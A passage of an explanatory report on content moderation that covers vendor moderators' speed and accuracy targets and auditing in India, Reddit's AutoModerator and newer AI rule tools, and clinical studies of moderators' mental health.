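The University of Queensland describes the opposite outcome on some platforms, where moderators were more likely to remove such content altogether. The same awkward menu can therefore lead to a false negative or an excessive penalty, depending on which shortcut a moderator takes. The platform's records will show the excessive penalty as an ordinary removal, and a model trained on past decisions would learn it as one.

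Another moderator reviewed text and images using software that highlighted suspect words in yellow. Her supervisor told her to leave no highlighted words on a profile. The researchers watched her remove them without considering the context, so she would have treated a joke and a threat containing the same word the same way.

A moderator who works this way does not improve on the software's precision. If the moderator in the earlier example had removed everything in her queue, about 92% of her removals would have been wrong, instead of 37%.

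Insecure employment makes these shortcuts more attractive. A message in one freelance moderator's work group said that anyone who couldn't complete their targets could leave. Jobs are scarce in India, so few moderators are likely to complain.

### Nineteen seconds and 75 mistakes

Moderators in the study routinely received around 1,500 items in an eight-hour shift. That leaves about 19 seconds for each item, or just under 17 if the moderator takes an hour of breaks. (FanBase's moderators had a target of 500 tickets a week.) The accuracy target was at least 95%, which permits up to 75 wrong decisions in a shift of 1,500 items.

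Other Indian moderators have described even tighter targets. Reuters' *Indian Facebook content monitoring workers complain of low-pay, stress on job* (2019) drew on interviews with seven people who had reviewed Facebook and Instagram posts for the vendor Genpact in Hyderabad. On a busy day, those who checked for nudity and pornography each viewed 2,000 posts in eight hours, or one every 14 seconds. One moderator gave the accuracy target as 98%, which would allow 40 errors on such a day. Nudity is usually quick to recognise, though, so this pace may have been no harder to keep than 19 seconds per post in a mixed queue.

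An average also does not show how moderators divide their time. If 1,200 of the 1,500 items take ten seconds each, the other 300 can have 56 seconds each, which is enough to read a short thread. Moderators can do this only while the queue contains plenty of easy items, so the job gets harder if a platform automates those items and keeps the same target.

### Predicting the auditor

Every item counts towards a speed target, but auditors check only a sample of decisions for accuracy. *The secret lives of Facebook moderators in America* (Newton, 2019) draws on interviews with a dozen current and former employees to describe the audits at a site in Phoenix, Arizona, that the vendor Cognizant ran for Facebook. Facebook randomly selected 50 or 60 of a moderator's roughly 1,500 weekly decisions, and a second Cognizant employee reviewed them. Facebook staff then checked some of that reviewer's verdicts.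 Correctly removing a post but citing the wrong rule counted as an error. The accuracy target was 95%, and the site usually scored in the high 80s or low 90s.

With so few decisions in the sample, luck matters a great deal. Suppose auditors check 50 decisions a week and would agree with a given moderator at a rate *a*. To reach 95%, she can have at most two errors in the sample, and if the errors are independent her chance of passing is:

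*a*⁵⁰ + 50*a*⁴⁹(1 − *a*) + 1,225*a*⁴⁸(1 − *a*)²

If *a* is 97%, she still falls below the target in about 19% of weeks. A colleague with an *a* of 92% meets it in about 23% of weeks. An average over several months would distinguish the two fairly well, but a single week's score is weak evidence about either. At Phoenix, a score below 95 put a moderator's job at risk.

The score also weights false positives and false negatives equally. In the worked example's queue, about 8% of posts were violations, so a moderator who left everything up would score 92%. The Phoenix site happened to have the same score when Newton wrote about it.

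Since the score measures agreement with the auditor, a moderator scores highest by predicting the auditor's decision. Suppose she is 70% sure that a post is a real threat but expects this auditor to read it as a joke. She is more likely to earn the point by leaving the post up, even though removing it is more likely to be right. One Phoenix moderator, whom Newton calls Miguel, said "This number is fake" and pointed out that if he and the auditor both allowed an obvious heroin sale, the system would record a correct decision.

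The two goals coincide when auditors apply the policy well, but sometimes there was no clear policy. Facebook's rules didn't explicitly prohibit images of erotic choking, so a team leader at Phoenix declared that they could stay up unless the fingers depressed the skin. Moderators told Newton that managers discouraged them from taking such questions to Facebook, apparently to avoid annoying the client. A moderator who knew the team leader's test could score well with an auditor who also knew it, whether or not Facebook would have approved. Facebook's own staff audited a smaller sample and could catch such a local rule only if one of those images was in it.

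Moderators could also contest an error, which they called "getting the point back". This was a sensible safeguard, since auditors make mistakes, but it gave moderators a reason to argue over every lost point. Barrett (2020), in *Who Moderates the Social Media Giants?*, found that disputes with quality reviewers took up time and attention and worsened the atmosphere at work. At Phoenix, one former auditor said that moderators had waited by his car and threatened to beat him up. An auditor under such pressure might start predicting the moderators' decisions.

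Indian vendors also have auditors, whom Ahmad calls quality analysts. On some contracts, moderators could delete a post or even ban a user. On others, they could only tag a post with the rule it seemed to break, and an analyst or team leader might make the final decision.

### Contracts between platforms and vendors

Ahmad's fieldwork helps explain why moderators struggle to get targets changed. She conducted 35 interviews between January and April 2019, though her earlier note on the fieldwork counts 38. Nine were with moderators, and three were with "content operators" at Indian platforms, some of whom oversaw freelance moderators. The others were with vendors' managers, domestic platforms, trade unions and civil society organisations. No international platform took part, so her account of their demands comes mainly from the people who had to meet them.

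A platform and a vendor sign a service level agreement, a contract that sets measurable standards such as how much content the vendor will review and how quickly. The platform writes the policies, manages the training, and either develops the moderation software or sets strict standards for it. The vendor handles wages, leave and discipline, and gives each moderator monthly targets that depend on the queue, the format and the size of the team. If a moderator misses these targets, the vendor first issues a formal warning, then moves the moderator to simpler work, and eventually dismisses them. During the notice period of one to three months, the moderator does not receive the usual wages but can apply for another project at the same vendor.

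A moderator who thinks 19 seconds is too little time to review hate speech has to complain to a manager who controls neither the policy nor the software and has promised the client a certain volume of work. Ahmad found that moderators negotiated pay and training individually, through personal relationships, and that managers often dismissed their requests. The platforms stayed out of disputes between vendors and moderators.

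Publicity may have more effect. Reuters reported in early 2019 that some entry-level moderators at Genpact earned 100,000 rupees a year, about $1,400, though Facebook said that benefits made their actual pay much higher. A later Reuters story in DT Next reported that by August Genpact had raised the minimum pay for new recruits to its Facebook teams to 250,000 rupees. Genpact attributed the rise to its annual review, so the timing is at most weak evidence that publicity caused it.

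### Software that assigns, times and scores the work

In 2026, the Aapti Institute, a research organisation, and GIZ, Germany's development agency, published a report on algorithmic management, the use of software to do a manager's tasks, potentially from hiring to dismissal. They drew on more than 35 expert interviews and three consultations about moderators and data workers in sub-Saharan Africa, South-East Asia and South Asia. Their report is good evidence that certain practices exist in the industry, but weaker evidence of how common they are at Indian vendors.

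Under the arrangement described, a moderator logs in and receives tasks from a queue, often finishing one before the next appears. The software measures speed, accuracy and volume, and may also track breaks and idle time. A companion report, GIZ (2026), adds that some systems monitor keystrokes and errors in real time. Some companies also use webcams to verify who is doing the work. Poor results on these measures can lead to a warning or the loss of the worker's account.

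One expert mentioned a limit of 50 seconds a task, and another said that moderators at one workplace could not skip any ticket. Hard posts stay online for longer when moderators can skip them, and a ban on skipping would have stopped the audio moderator from leaving impersonations for somebody else. But a ban also means that a moderator has to rush a decision about a post in slang she doesn't know. A vendor could avoid both problems by letting moderators escalate hard posts without counting the time against them.

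Managers at some firms still assign tasks, and at one firm a worker under strain was able to talk to a supervisor about a lighter workload. Aapti Institute and GIZ worry that such conversations become harder as software takes over managers' work. They also heard that workers find ways to resist or cheat the systems.

Pay can strengthen the effect of a target. UNI Global Union's *The People Behind the Screens* (2025) draws on a survey of 206 moderators worldwide and interviews with more than forty in six countries. UNI, a federation of unions, campaigns on moderators' behalf, and its findings aren't specific to India. Many interviewees said that productivity bonuses made up as much as half their pay. A moderator in Tunisia said that daily video targets had more than doubled in a year, and that people played videos at double or triple speed to keep up. Even at triple speed, a three-minute video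 takes a minute, about as long as three items take at the Indian pace. Some moderators also switched off a tool that blurred disturbing images, because the blur hid details they needed for precise labeling and their performance figures dropped.

### Errors that more time would and wouldn't fix

One way to tell whether working conditions caused an error is to ask whether the same moderator would have got the post right with more time and no penalty for taking it. The audio moderator probably would have, since she knew that de-ranking was an option and avoided it only because the process was long. The moderator who removed the highlighted words might have, if her supervisor had let her. But Chatterjee and colleagues also found that the tools that fill the queue often separate a post from the conversation around it, so extra time would do little to help a moderator who can't see what the post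 was replying to.

Other errors come from the policy, and moderators could make them even with more time per video. After a mass shooting in Las Vegas in 2017, managers at Phoenix would tell moderators to remove a video and then, a few hours later, to leave it up. These instructions appeared out of order in an internal news feed, and six current and former employees told Newton that they had made mistakes because an outdated post was at the top.

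A clear rule can also give a bad result even when a moderator follows it perfectly. Miguel left up a post saying that autistic people should be sterilised, because Facebook's policy at the time didn't protect autism the way it protected race and gender. An auditor would have marked his decision as correct. The fault was in the rule, so changing his working conditions wouldn't have helped.

Moderators also make mistakes because they lack local knowledge. In *Hard Questions*, Silver (2018), then Facebook's vice president of operations, wrote that the company wanted Spanish speakers from Mexico, not Spain, to review reports from Mexico, because it often takes a local to understand a word or the political climate. By that standard, it is odd to have people in India judge posts from South America. Barrett found that Facebook had expanded into distant markets without enough moderators who knew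 the languages and cultures, and he linked this to its inadequate attention to ethnic and religious violence in places such as Myanmar and Ethiopia. More time helps only a little, because moderators can look up a word that puzzles them but won't look up an insult they take for an ordinary word.

The causes combine, because a moderator who doesn't know a country well needs extra time most, and a vague rule takes longer to apply. No one in these studies rechecked a random sample of decisions, so the studies can't show how many errors each cause produced. The figure of 75 a day is what the target permits, and the real number could be lower or much higher.

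Barrett cites Mark Zuckerberg's 2018 admission that Facebook's moderators made the wrong call in more than one in ten cases. Barrett calculated that this would mean 300,000 mistakes a day if moderators reviewed all of the three million items that users and software reported daily. But Zuckerberg's rate combines mistakes caused by bad, poorly understood rules with mistakes caused by applying good rules too quickly.

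The interviews and shared screens establish that moderators take particular shortcuts and why they benefit from them. The audio moderator's case is persuasive because the researchers saw the extra steps, and because someone being watched would be more likely to take extra care than to skip work. Chatterjee and colleagues also argue that the structure of the industry makes thorough judgement impossible, but sixteen interviews can't support a claim that broad. Ahmad is more cautious and says her chapter doesn't trace a link between how vendors organise the work and how much hate speech spreads.

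A platform could directly measure how time limits affect accuracy by giving comparable moderators the same posts, with 20 seconds per post for some and 60 for others. People with local knowledge and no time limit would then judge the posts without seeing the earlier decisions. Barrett recommended doubling the number of moderators, which at the Indian pace would raise the time per item from 19 to 38 seconds. Such a test would show how many errors the extra time would prevent.

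### The case for targets

Silver defended Facebook's checks as a way of keeping reviewers' personal views out of decisions. She wrote that, in theory, two people who review the same post should always make the same decision. Facebook therefore audited a sample of decisions each week and checked the auditors' work too. Her argument is good, because a user shouldn't lose a post just because it reached a moderator with strong opinions. Consistency also makes mistakes easier to fix. If a whole team misreads a rule in the same way, the policy team can correct everyone at once, which is much easier than correcting many moderators who each read it differently.

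There is also a case for speed, because a violent post does harm while it waits in a queue. If moderators spent a minute on each item instead of 19 seconds, the same team would review about a third as many.

Silver denied that reviewers had to evaluate a set number of posts. She later told Reuters that Facebook tracked handling time to judge whether it needed more reviewers or clearer policies, though she acknowledged that some older procedures may have made moderators feel pressured. Slow decisions are a useful sign of a confusing rule, but the moderators at Genpact experienced the measurement as a target. Miguel had no quota at Phoenix either, yet managers asked him to explain himself when his daily total fell into the 200s.

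The argument from consistency supports an accuracy target much better than a speed target. But Chatterjee and colleagues found that decisions were plausible rather than consistent, which suggests that a 95% accuracy target doesn't guarantee that moderators decide alike. They had no comparison group without targets, however, and moderators might disagree even more if nobody checked their work.

The researchers propose some changes that would leave the targets in place: a rulebook that moderators can consult quickly, separate queues for different violations, and the same number of steps for every action. The last change would take little work. If de-ranking an impersonation had taken two steps, as removing it did, the audio moderator could have followed the rule without falling behind.

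## Reddit's AutoModerator and the volunteers who configure it

On Reddit, the people who review posts also write the software's rules, whereas the Indian moderator who deleted every word highlighted in yellow presumably had no say in which words the software highlighted. Volunteers moderate Reddit's more than 100,000 forums, known as subreddits. They enforce each community's own rules, while Reddit's staff enforce separate platform-wide rules. The volunteers have no wage, vendor or daily quota, but they also work through a queue that software helps to fill.

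The main tool of Reddit's volunteer moderators is AutoModerator, which a user named Chad Birch built to help him moderate a forum about video games. According to MIT Technology Review's *Reddit’s automoderator is the future of the internet, and deeply imperfect* (2019), Reddit adopted it across the whole site in 2015. AutoModerator applies rules that each subreddit's moderators write, rather than scoring posts as a classifier does.

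### A condition, an action and an exception

In a simple rule, the condition might be that a comment contains a word from a list of insults. The action is to hide the comment and put it in the moderators' queue. The exception is for moderators' own comments, since they may need to quote an insult when they explain why they removed a comment.

The rule's action determines whether a person checks the software's work. If AutoModerator deletes the comment, a false positive stays deleted unless the commenter complains. If it only reports the comment, a real insult stays visible until a moderator reviews it. AutoModerator has no threshold to adjust, so moderators trade one kind of error for the other by changing the word list, the action or the exceptions.

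Some rules don't depend on a comment's wording. Abonizio, Goldberg and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Intelligence Online*, describe a subreddit that grew from 15 million to 20 million members in about a month. Many newcomers hadn't read the rules, so the moderators created a label for posts that attracted a lot of bad comments. Only people who had been active for a while could comment on posts with this label. Because this blocks polite newcomers and still allows rude comments from longtime members, it would be a poor way to run a whole forum, but it is reasonable for a few heated threads.

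AutoModerator and user reports are the two main sources of items in the moderation queue, according to *Think about it like you’re a firefighter* (2025), a study of how Reddit moderators use the queue.

### The work AutoModerator removed and the work it created

For *Human-Machine Collaboration for Content Regulation* (2019), Jhaver, Birman and colleagues spent over a year as Reddit moderators and interviewed 16 others. This gave them first-hand experience of the work they were asking about, which hardly any researcher has had at a commercial platform. Their interviewees came from some of the largest subreddits, including r/politics and r/space, where nobody could read everything, so the findings may not apply to a forum with a few hundred members.

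AutoModerator took over much of the repetitive work. If moderators list a swear word, it finds every post with that word, and it can tell the author what was wrong. It also spares volunteers from reading some of the abuse. About 22% of all submissions to Reddit between March and October 2018, or some 17.4 million posts, were later taken down, though not all by AutoModerator.

Even moderators of picture forums found AutoModerator useful, although it couldn't analyse images. Robert Peck, who moderated r/pics and r/aww, told MIT Technology Review that he configured it to check titles for parentheses, which spam accounts often used. A rule like this takes little effort and works until spammers change their habit.

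Most of the new work arose because AutoModerator couldn't take context into account. In 2016 many people wanted to discuss Donald Trump's recorded remark about grabbing women's genitals, and AutoModerator flagged their posts for containing the word he had used. Annoyed users then had to ask a moderator to reinstate their posts. Handling these requests took time, but moderators also learned from them which rule was at fault, and a moderator who knew how could restore the post and rewrite the rule straight away. At MegaTech, a contractor who disliked a rule had to persuade SecPol to change it.

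Complaints are an unreliable way to find mistakes, though, because an author who gives up and leaves never reports a false positive. Jhaver and colleagues concluded that moderators needed tools for auditing their rules. In *ModSandbox* (2022), Song, Lee and colleagues surveyed and interviewed AutoModerator users and found that they still spent a lot of time checking that their rules worked as intended. The researchers built a tool, described in *ModSandbox* (2023), that tries a rule on existing posts and points out likely false positives and false negatives. This should catch familiar mistakes before a rule goes live. It would have helped less with the Trump discussion, because the archive would have held few similar posts before the recording came out.

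Repairs also depended on who understood the rules. Writing them takes some technical skill, which Jhaver and colleagues found was concentrated in a few people on each team. The other moderators could see that a post had disappeared but didn't know how to stop it happening again. The rules remained in place after an expert left. Horne (2026), in *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules*, mentions rules that may have been written years ago by someone who has since left the subreddit. A volunteer who inherits them may understand the software about as poorly as a contractor at a vendor does, but unlike the contractor, she is allowed to open the file and learn how it works.

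Much of what moderators enforce isn't written in any file. In *Decoding the Rule Book*, Kim, Beniwal and colleagues used past decisions to recover subreddits' unwritten criteria as tables that score expressions by how strongly they are associated with removal. These tables predicted removals about as well as neural network models did. They could help a new moderator learn how a community works in practice. But if the past decisions include AutoModerator's removals, some of the recovered criteria may be its word lists.

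Qinglai He and colleagues measured how volunteers' activity changed when communities began using bots, a category broader than AutoModerator. *Platform Governance with Algorithm-Based Content Moderation* reports that volunteers did 20.9% more policing, especially under subjective rules, even though machines had taken over some of the work. In larger communities they also gave more explanations and suggestions, and volunteers became more likely to stay. In an earlier version of the study, *The Effects of Machine-powered Platform Governance*, the researchers used data from 156 subreddits and interpreted the change as strengthening the moderators' role as community managers.

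That interpretation is plausible, but the extra policing could also include correcting the bot's mistakes. Communities also choose when to adopt a bot, and a forum that expects trouble may adopt one just before the trouble arrives. The better retention counts against the most pessimistic interpretation, since volunteers who found the new work unbearable could quit. Unlike MegaTech's contractors, they also had no speed target, so a volunteer could spend an evening on three difficult disputes without falling short of one.

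### Choosing in advance where a model can act alone

A keyword rule is easy to control but ignores context, while a trained model considers some context but makes mistakes that are hard to predict. Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, tested a way to combine them. People choose in advance which kinds of comment they trust the model to handle, and the model acts alone only on those. In the experiment, participants used keywords to make these choices.

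| Method | Comments it reports | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Keywords alone | Those containing a chosen word | P(toxic given the word) |
| Model alone | Those the model predicts are toxic | P(toxic given the prediction) |
| Conditional delegation | Those that meet both conditions | P(toxic given the word and the prediction) |

Suppose 1,000 comments contain the word "you" and 100 of them are toxic. A keyword rule reports all 1,000, so its precision is 10%. If the model predicts that 80 of the toxic comments and 20 of the harmless ones are toxic, conditional delegation reports only those 100 comments, with a precision of 80%. In the experiment, "you" was a useful keyword on one of the datasets because the model was good at distinguishing personal attacks from ordinary uses of the word.

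The researchers recruited 240 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and excluded six who did badly on a short test. Each participant searched a collection of comments for possible keywords, read the results and submitted at least ten rules. Participants earned a bonus of ten cents for every 100 toxic comments their rules reported, minus ten cents for every 100 harmless ones, up to two dollars.

The task had four versions. One group worked without the model and wrote plain keyword rules, as AutoModerator users do. A second group saw the model's prediction for each comment. A third also saw the words behind each prediction highlighted, and a fourth had the highlights plus a list of the 15 words the model relied on most often. Half of each group worked with about 23,000 Wikipedia comments, which were similar to the model's training data, and the other half with 22,000 Reddit comments, which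 were unlike that data.

Conditional delegation was more precise than the model alone on both datasets. On Wikipedia, both delegation and the model alone beat the keyword rules, but on Reddit, delegation did no better than keywords. When the researchers evaluated each person's rules as a set, the group with the list of 15 words did significantly worse than the group that never saw the model.

The model was much weaker on Reddit. Even when it acted only on comments it scored above 0.93, just 58% of those comments were toxic. A common swear word that was good evidence of abuse on Wikipedia often appeared in harmless Reddit comments. More than half of the participants who saw the model's predictions on Reddit still chose the word, but it wasn't among the ten most popular choices of those working without the model. Lai and colleagues suggest that the list steered people towards such words, but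 that can't fully explain this choice, since people without the list chose the word about as often.

Participants also didn't seem to notice how bad the model was. Their confidence in it averaged 3.63 out of 5 and did not differ significantly between the two datasets. This suggests that control alone may not fix automated moderation, because people can choose where to trust a model and still choose badly, particularly without feedback.

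Conditional delegation can raise precision but never recall, because it reports only some of the comments that the model would report alone. The researchers accepted this because volunteers are short of time and already ignore most comments that fall outside their rules. The tradeoff would be a bad one for threats of violence. The participants weren't moderators, and they spent roughly ten minutes on their rules. Experienced moderators would know their community's vocabulary and might do better.

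The paper also mentions a less formal trial in which the researchers had used a version of their model to report toxic comments on a real subreddit. The moderators asked them to shut it down because of false positives.

### Moderators' attitudes to newer AI tools

More recently, Abonizio and colleagues studied community moderators' views of AI across 13 communities on Reddit, Discord, Slack, Mastodon and BlueSky. They spent two to four hours with each of 26 moderators and 13 members, read moderators' private discussions as they unfolded, and watched some moderators work. The team came from ReD Associates, a consultancy, and Jigsaw, a unit of Google that was developing a moderation tool.

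Many moderators were wary of automation and uncomfortable about any link to AI research. Some were too burned out to speculate about future tools. At a two-day workshop, nine moderators tried a Jigsaw prototype that let them write a rule in ordinary language, test it on past comments and revise it. Their anxiety eased once they could define the rules themselves. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the nine had agreed to take part and the people building the tool were in the room.

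The moderators mostly asked for help understanding posts rather than for automatic removal. In one subreddit about gender and identity, a user's long personal story included the phrase "I'm a real woman", which could have been an affirmation or a jab at trans women. The moderator looked at the user's history, found that she was active in anti-trans communities, and removed both the comment and the user. Several workshop participants independently sketched a tool that would gather such history in one place. The moderators did not want to automate the coaching of well-meaning members, which many considered the most meaningful part of the role.

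Written rules were also a poor guide to what moderators did. All 13 communities relaxed their rules at certain times or in certain places. A Discord server about UFOs banned personal attacks but had a channel where members could insult one another for hours, as long as they avoided racist slurs and bullying. A model that enforced the published rules in that channel would produce many false positives.

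Moderators would accept a cruder tool in some situations. One moderator of a local forum in a disaster-prone area said that an AI that removed too many posts would be fine during a hurricane, when a blackout might leave the entire team offline.

Reddit is now offering its volunteers something similar to the prototype. In August 2026 it announced a wider release of Rules Hub, in which a large language model judges whether a post violates the intent of a rule. Moderators write the rule and decide whether suspected violations are queued or removed. According to Horne, they can test a rule on old posts and read logs of why the system acted. These features provide some of the auditing that Jhaver and colleagues found lacking. Moderators from more than 700 communities had tried Rules Hub, but Reddit said it wasn't ready to replace existing systems in larger or more complicated communities. The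 Next Web's *Reddit’s new Rules Hub uses AI to enforce moderation by intent* (2026) reports that Reddit eventually plans to replace AutoModerator's enforcement functions and keep the rest.

Rules in plain language should make teams less dependent on one technical expert. But a moderator can work out exactly what a keyword rule will do by reading it, and she can't do that with a rule that a language model interprets. Reddit also controls the model, so an update could change how the system applies a rule even if the volunteers haven't edited it.

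### Control in a commercial queue

Unlike the volunteers who configure AutoModerator, a commercial moderator usually can't see why the classifier flagged a post or add an exception when it keeps making the same mistake. Her decisions may eventually help to retrain it, but only slowly, and she doesn't choose what it learns.

Reddit's experience is a good reason to give her more information and some power to correct recurring errors. It doesn't show that this would make moderation more accurate overall, because none of these studies compared error rates in communities with and without such control. The conditional delegation experiment comes closest, and its benefits depended heavily on how good the model was.

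A large platform could not simply copy this arrangement either, because a bad rule on Facebook might affect several countries. A bad AutoModerator rule affects one subreddit, whose members can complain to the person who wrote it. Jigsaw was cautious even about volunteers, and gave its tool to professional trust and safety teams instead after early tests raised concerns about misuse. A platform could start by giving moderators smaller powers. It could show them which phrase triggered a flag, let them propose an exception for one language, and try the exception on old posts before a second person approves it.

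The performance targets would have to change too, because a contractor with 19 seconds per item would have a strong incentive to write whatever rule empties the queue fastest. A volunteer who writes a careless rule, by contrast, has to deal with angry members of a forum she probably cares about.

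## What moderation does to moderators: the clinical evidence

Interviews such as those at FanBase do not show how many moderators are ill. Gauthier, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *I've Seen Enough*, tried to find out by giving moderators standard psychiatric questionnaires and, in a smaller group, clinical interviews.

The team, psychologists at the University of Washington, studied two samples. The first was 166 moderators they reached by emailing international contractors, mainly in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines. Their average age was just under 28, nearly three quarters were men, and 79% earned $30,000 a year or less. They spent an average of three hours a day on distressing material, and two thirds had moderated child abuse. Each filled in one survey and received $50.

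The second sample was 45 people in the Seattle area. Nineteen were moderators, and the other 26 were data labellers and technology support workers with similar hours and incomes, whose jobs weren't supposed to involve distressing material. Trained interviewers assessed both groups twice, three months apart. More than half of the moderators earned at least $90,000, so they were not typical of moderators worldwide.

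### When viewing counts as trauma

People with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) have unwanted memories of a traumatic event, avoid reminders of it, and are often tense or sleep badly. American psychiatrists diagnose it using a manual called the DSM-5, which requires that the person experienced a trauma involving death, serious injury or sexual violence. Since 2013, the manual has counted "repeated or extreme exposure to aversive details" of such events as trauma, for example when police officers keep hearing about child abuse.

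The manual excludes exposure through television, pictures or electronic media unless it is part of the person's work. Watching videos of killings can therefore meet the trauma requirement for a moderator who reviews them, but not for someone who watches them outside work. A diagnosis also requires symptoms, and most people who go through a potentially traumatic event never develop PTSD. Gauthier and colleagues cite an estimate that 4% do.

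*Secondary Trauma by Internet Content Moderation* (Martinez-Sadurni, Casanovas and colleagues, 2024) describes one moderator with PTSD at a Barcelona hospital. A single case can show that the diagnosis is possible in this job, but not how common it is.

### What the questionnaires and interviews found

In the table, "probable" means someone scored above the cut-off clinicians use to identify people likely to have the condition.

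| Measure | International moderators (166) | US moderators (19) | US comparison workers (26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probable PTSD, by questionnaire | 25.9% | 26.3% | 15.4% |
| Current PTSD, by interview | No interviews | 1 person | Nobody |
| Probable depression, by questionnaire | 48.5% | 42.1% | 30.8% |
| Current mood disorder, by interview | No interviews | 3 people | Nobody |
| Moderate or severe bodily symptoms | 68.7% | 89.5% | 50.0% |
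| Hazardous drinking | 18.3% | 10.5% | 38.5% |

Bodily symptoms here are complaints such as headaches and stomach trouble, which often accompany stress. The international moderators' average PTSD and depression scores were below the clinical cut-offs, so the high percentages reflect a large minority who were doing badly rather than illness across the whole workforce. The paper also gives a PTSD rate of 47.8% for this sample, calculated by dividing the same 43 people by the 90 who reported a qualifying trauma instead of by all 166.

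Gauthier and colleagues compare the questionnaire rates of about 26% with national surveys, in which 0.2% to 8.4% of people had PTSD in the past year. This comparison probably exaggerates the gap, because those surveys used diagnostic interviews. In the US sample, five of the 19 moderators scored above the PTSD cut-off on the questionnaire, but the interviewers diagnosed only one. The questionnaire covered any trauma in a person's life, while the interview ratings seem to have been mostly about trauma from work, so the two methods didn't measure quite the same thing. Even so, if this small group is any guide, fewer than a quarter of moderators would receive a diagnosis.

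Moderators and comparison workers differed most in how severe interviewers judged their PTSD symptoms to be. On a scale from 0 to 80, moderators averaged 5.6 and comparison workers 0.04. The paper reports this as *d* = 1.50, meaning that the difference between the averages was one and a half times the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. Psychologists usually call any *d* above 0.8 large.

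But an average of 5.6 out of 80 is well below a clinical level, and much of the difference comes from how the interview worked. Interviewers rated symptoms only in people with a qualifying trauma. All 19 moderators had one through their work, compared with one of the 26 comparison workers. That person scored 1. The other 25 scored 0, as they almost had to, which gives the group's average of 0.04. The zeros also reduce the standard deviation, which makes *d* larger still. On the questionnaire, the moderators' average PTSD score was again higher (16.1 against 10.4), but a gap of that size could easily be due to chance in groups this small.

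The paper also reports risk ratios, which divide the share of moderators with a condition by the share of comparison workers with it. Eleven of the 19 moderators (58%) had experienced major depression at some point in their lives, compared with seven of the 26 comparison workers (27%), which gives a ratio of 2.15. Some of the moderators' episodes may have come years before they started moderating.

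For current mood disorders the ratio was 8.22, based on three cases among moderators and none among comparison workers. Dividing by zero is undefined, so the figure must depend on some correction. Counting the zero as half a person, for example, gives about 8.2. One case in the comparison group would have lowered the ratio to 4.1. If the job made no difference, all three cases among these 45 people would be moderators by chance about 7% of the time.

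After three months, the moderators and the customer support workers they were compared with no longer differed in depression or mood disorders. The difference in bodily symptoms, one of the clearer ones at the start, was no longer statistically significant. The gap in interviewer-rated PTSD symptoms remained, at *d* = 1.21. The comparison workers had been more likely than the moderators to drink hazardously at the start, so they weren't an especially healthy group. Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that customer support may itself be stressful, which would make moderation look less harmful than it is.

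### Exposure, colleagues and coping

For *Content moderator mental health, secondary trauma and wellbeing*, Spence and colleagues (2024) surveyed 167 moderators online. Those who saw something distressing every day reported more psychological distress and more secondary trauma, meaning trauma symptoms from other people's suffering, than those who saw it less than once a month. This difference would be expected if distressing material causes the harm. About 53% of the sample scored in the clinical range for distress.

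Spence and DeMarco (2025), in *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, repeated the survey at one international company in the entertainment industry. Of its roughly 200 moderators, 160 answered, a far higher response rate than most surveys of this workforce get. On a 40-point scale of distress, moderators who saw such material daily scored 4.7 points higher than those who saw it less than monthly, and 4.5 points higher than those who saw it weekly or monthly. The two less exposed groups differed by only 0.2 points, so the result looks more like a jump at daily exposure than a steady increase, although Spence and DeMarco call it a dose–response effect.

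Gauthier and colleagues, by contrast, found no significant link between moderators' symptoms and the hours a day they spent on distressing material. These results don't necessarily conflict. Spence compared moderators who saw such material every day with those who hardly ever did, whereas most of Gauthier's moderators saw it for a few hours a day, so she was in effect comparing two hours with four. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that employers' limits may have kept the hours too uniform for a relationship to appear. Their result doesn't show that a moderator could safely do eight hours a day.

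Both teams also looked at working conditions. In the 2024 survey, moderators had less distress and secondary trauma if they had supportive colleagues and heard how their work helped users, and more if they felt bad about taking breaks. When Spence and colleagues added these three factors to their analysis, the link with exposure was no longer significant. They conclude that a good work environment protects moderators from the effects of the content.

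Supportive colleagues may protect moderators, but the analysis doesn't establish this. The researchers would have to show that exposure does less damage to moderators who have such colleagues, and they didn't report testing that. Daily exposure might instead make people withdraw from colleagues or feel guilty about breaks, in which case adjusting for those factors would hide part of the harm from exposure.

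Gauthier and colleagues measured workplace culture with 13 statements, including one that wellness was part of the company's culture. In the international sample, moderators who rated the culture one standard deviation better had depression scores 0.16 standard deviations lower. The difference was 0.32 in the US analysis, which included the comparison workers. Culture ratings were not significantly linked to PTSD symptoms in either sample, and they did not predict symptoms three months later. Depressed people may also judge their employer more harshly, which could explain some of the link with depression. Gauthier and colleagues write that their findings "strongly implicate" the organisation, which overstates such a modest result.

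The best predictor in both samples was how often people had negative thoughts such as "I'm a loser", with a coefficient of up to 0.74 for depression. These thoughts are so close to being symptoms of depression that a strong link is almost inevitable. They also predicted symptoms three months later, but the analysis doesn't appear to have adjusted for how ill people were at the start, and depression often lasts that long.

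Avoidant coping, such as denying a problem or drinking to forget it, was associated with worse symptoms in both Gauthier's study and Spence and DeMarco's. In Spence and DeMarco's study, moderators who tackled problems directly were better off. Training moderators in coping may not be enough without changes to the queue, though, because a moderator on a fixed quota can't do much about the next video.

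### What the surveys can't establish about cause

None of these researchers assessed moderators before they started work. People with a history of depression might be more likely to take the job, or to stay in it because they have fewer alternatives. Gauthier and colleagues state that their research doesn't show that moderation causes mental illness.

Recruitment could bias the rates in either direction. Spence and colleagues used social media and asked moderators to pass the survey on, which may have attracted people with a grievance. Gauthier and colleagues relied partly on emails to contractors, and an employer can choose whom to encourage. Both of their samples included only people who still had the job, so anyone who had become too ill to work was missing. (Microsoft funded the study but had no role in its design or analysis.)

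The questionnaires are another source of doubt. Gonzalez and Matias (2025), in *Measuring the Mental Health of Content Reviewers, a Systematic Review*, examined 143 studies that tested psychological measures in related occupations and found serious gaps in testing in the regions where much moderation takes place. A cut-off score that works well in Seattle may identify too many or too few people in Manila.

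The longest follow-up among these studies is more reassuring. In *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators*, Savio, Balammal and colleagues (2025) tracked 311 moderators at the vendor TaskUs while the company offered them resilience training during paid time. On a scale from 10 to 50, their average secondary traumatic stress was 21.1 in the first three months, 21.5 after five to ten months and 21.2 after 11 to 16 months. Burnout rose slightly and resilience fell slightly.

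The study is evidence against the idea that most moderators deteriorate badly within a year. But the researchers worked for TaskUs, and without a comparison group they can't tell what the training contributed. TaskUs also screens applicants for psychological risk. All 311 moderators in the study had stayed for at least five months, which excludes anyone who quit in distress before then, and only 131 remained in the data at the last measurement.

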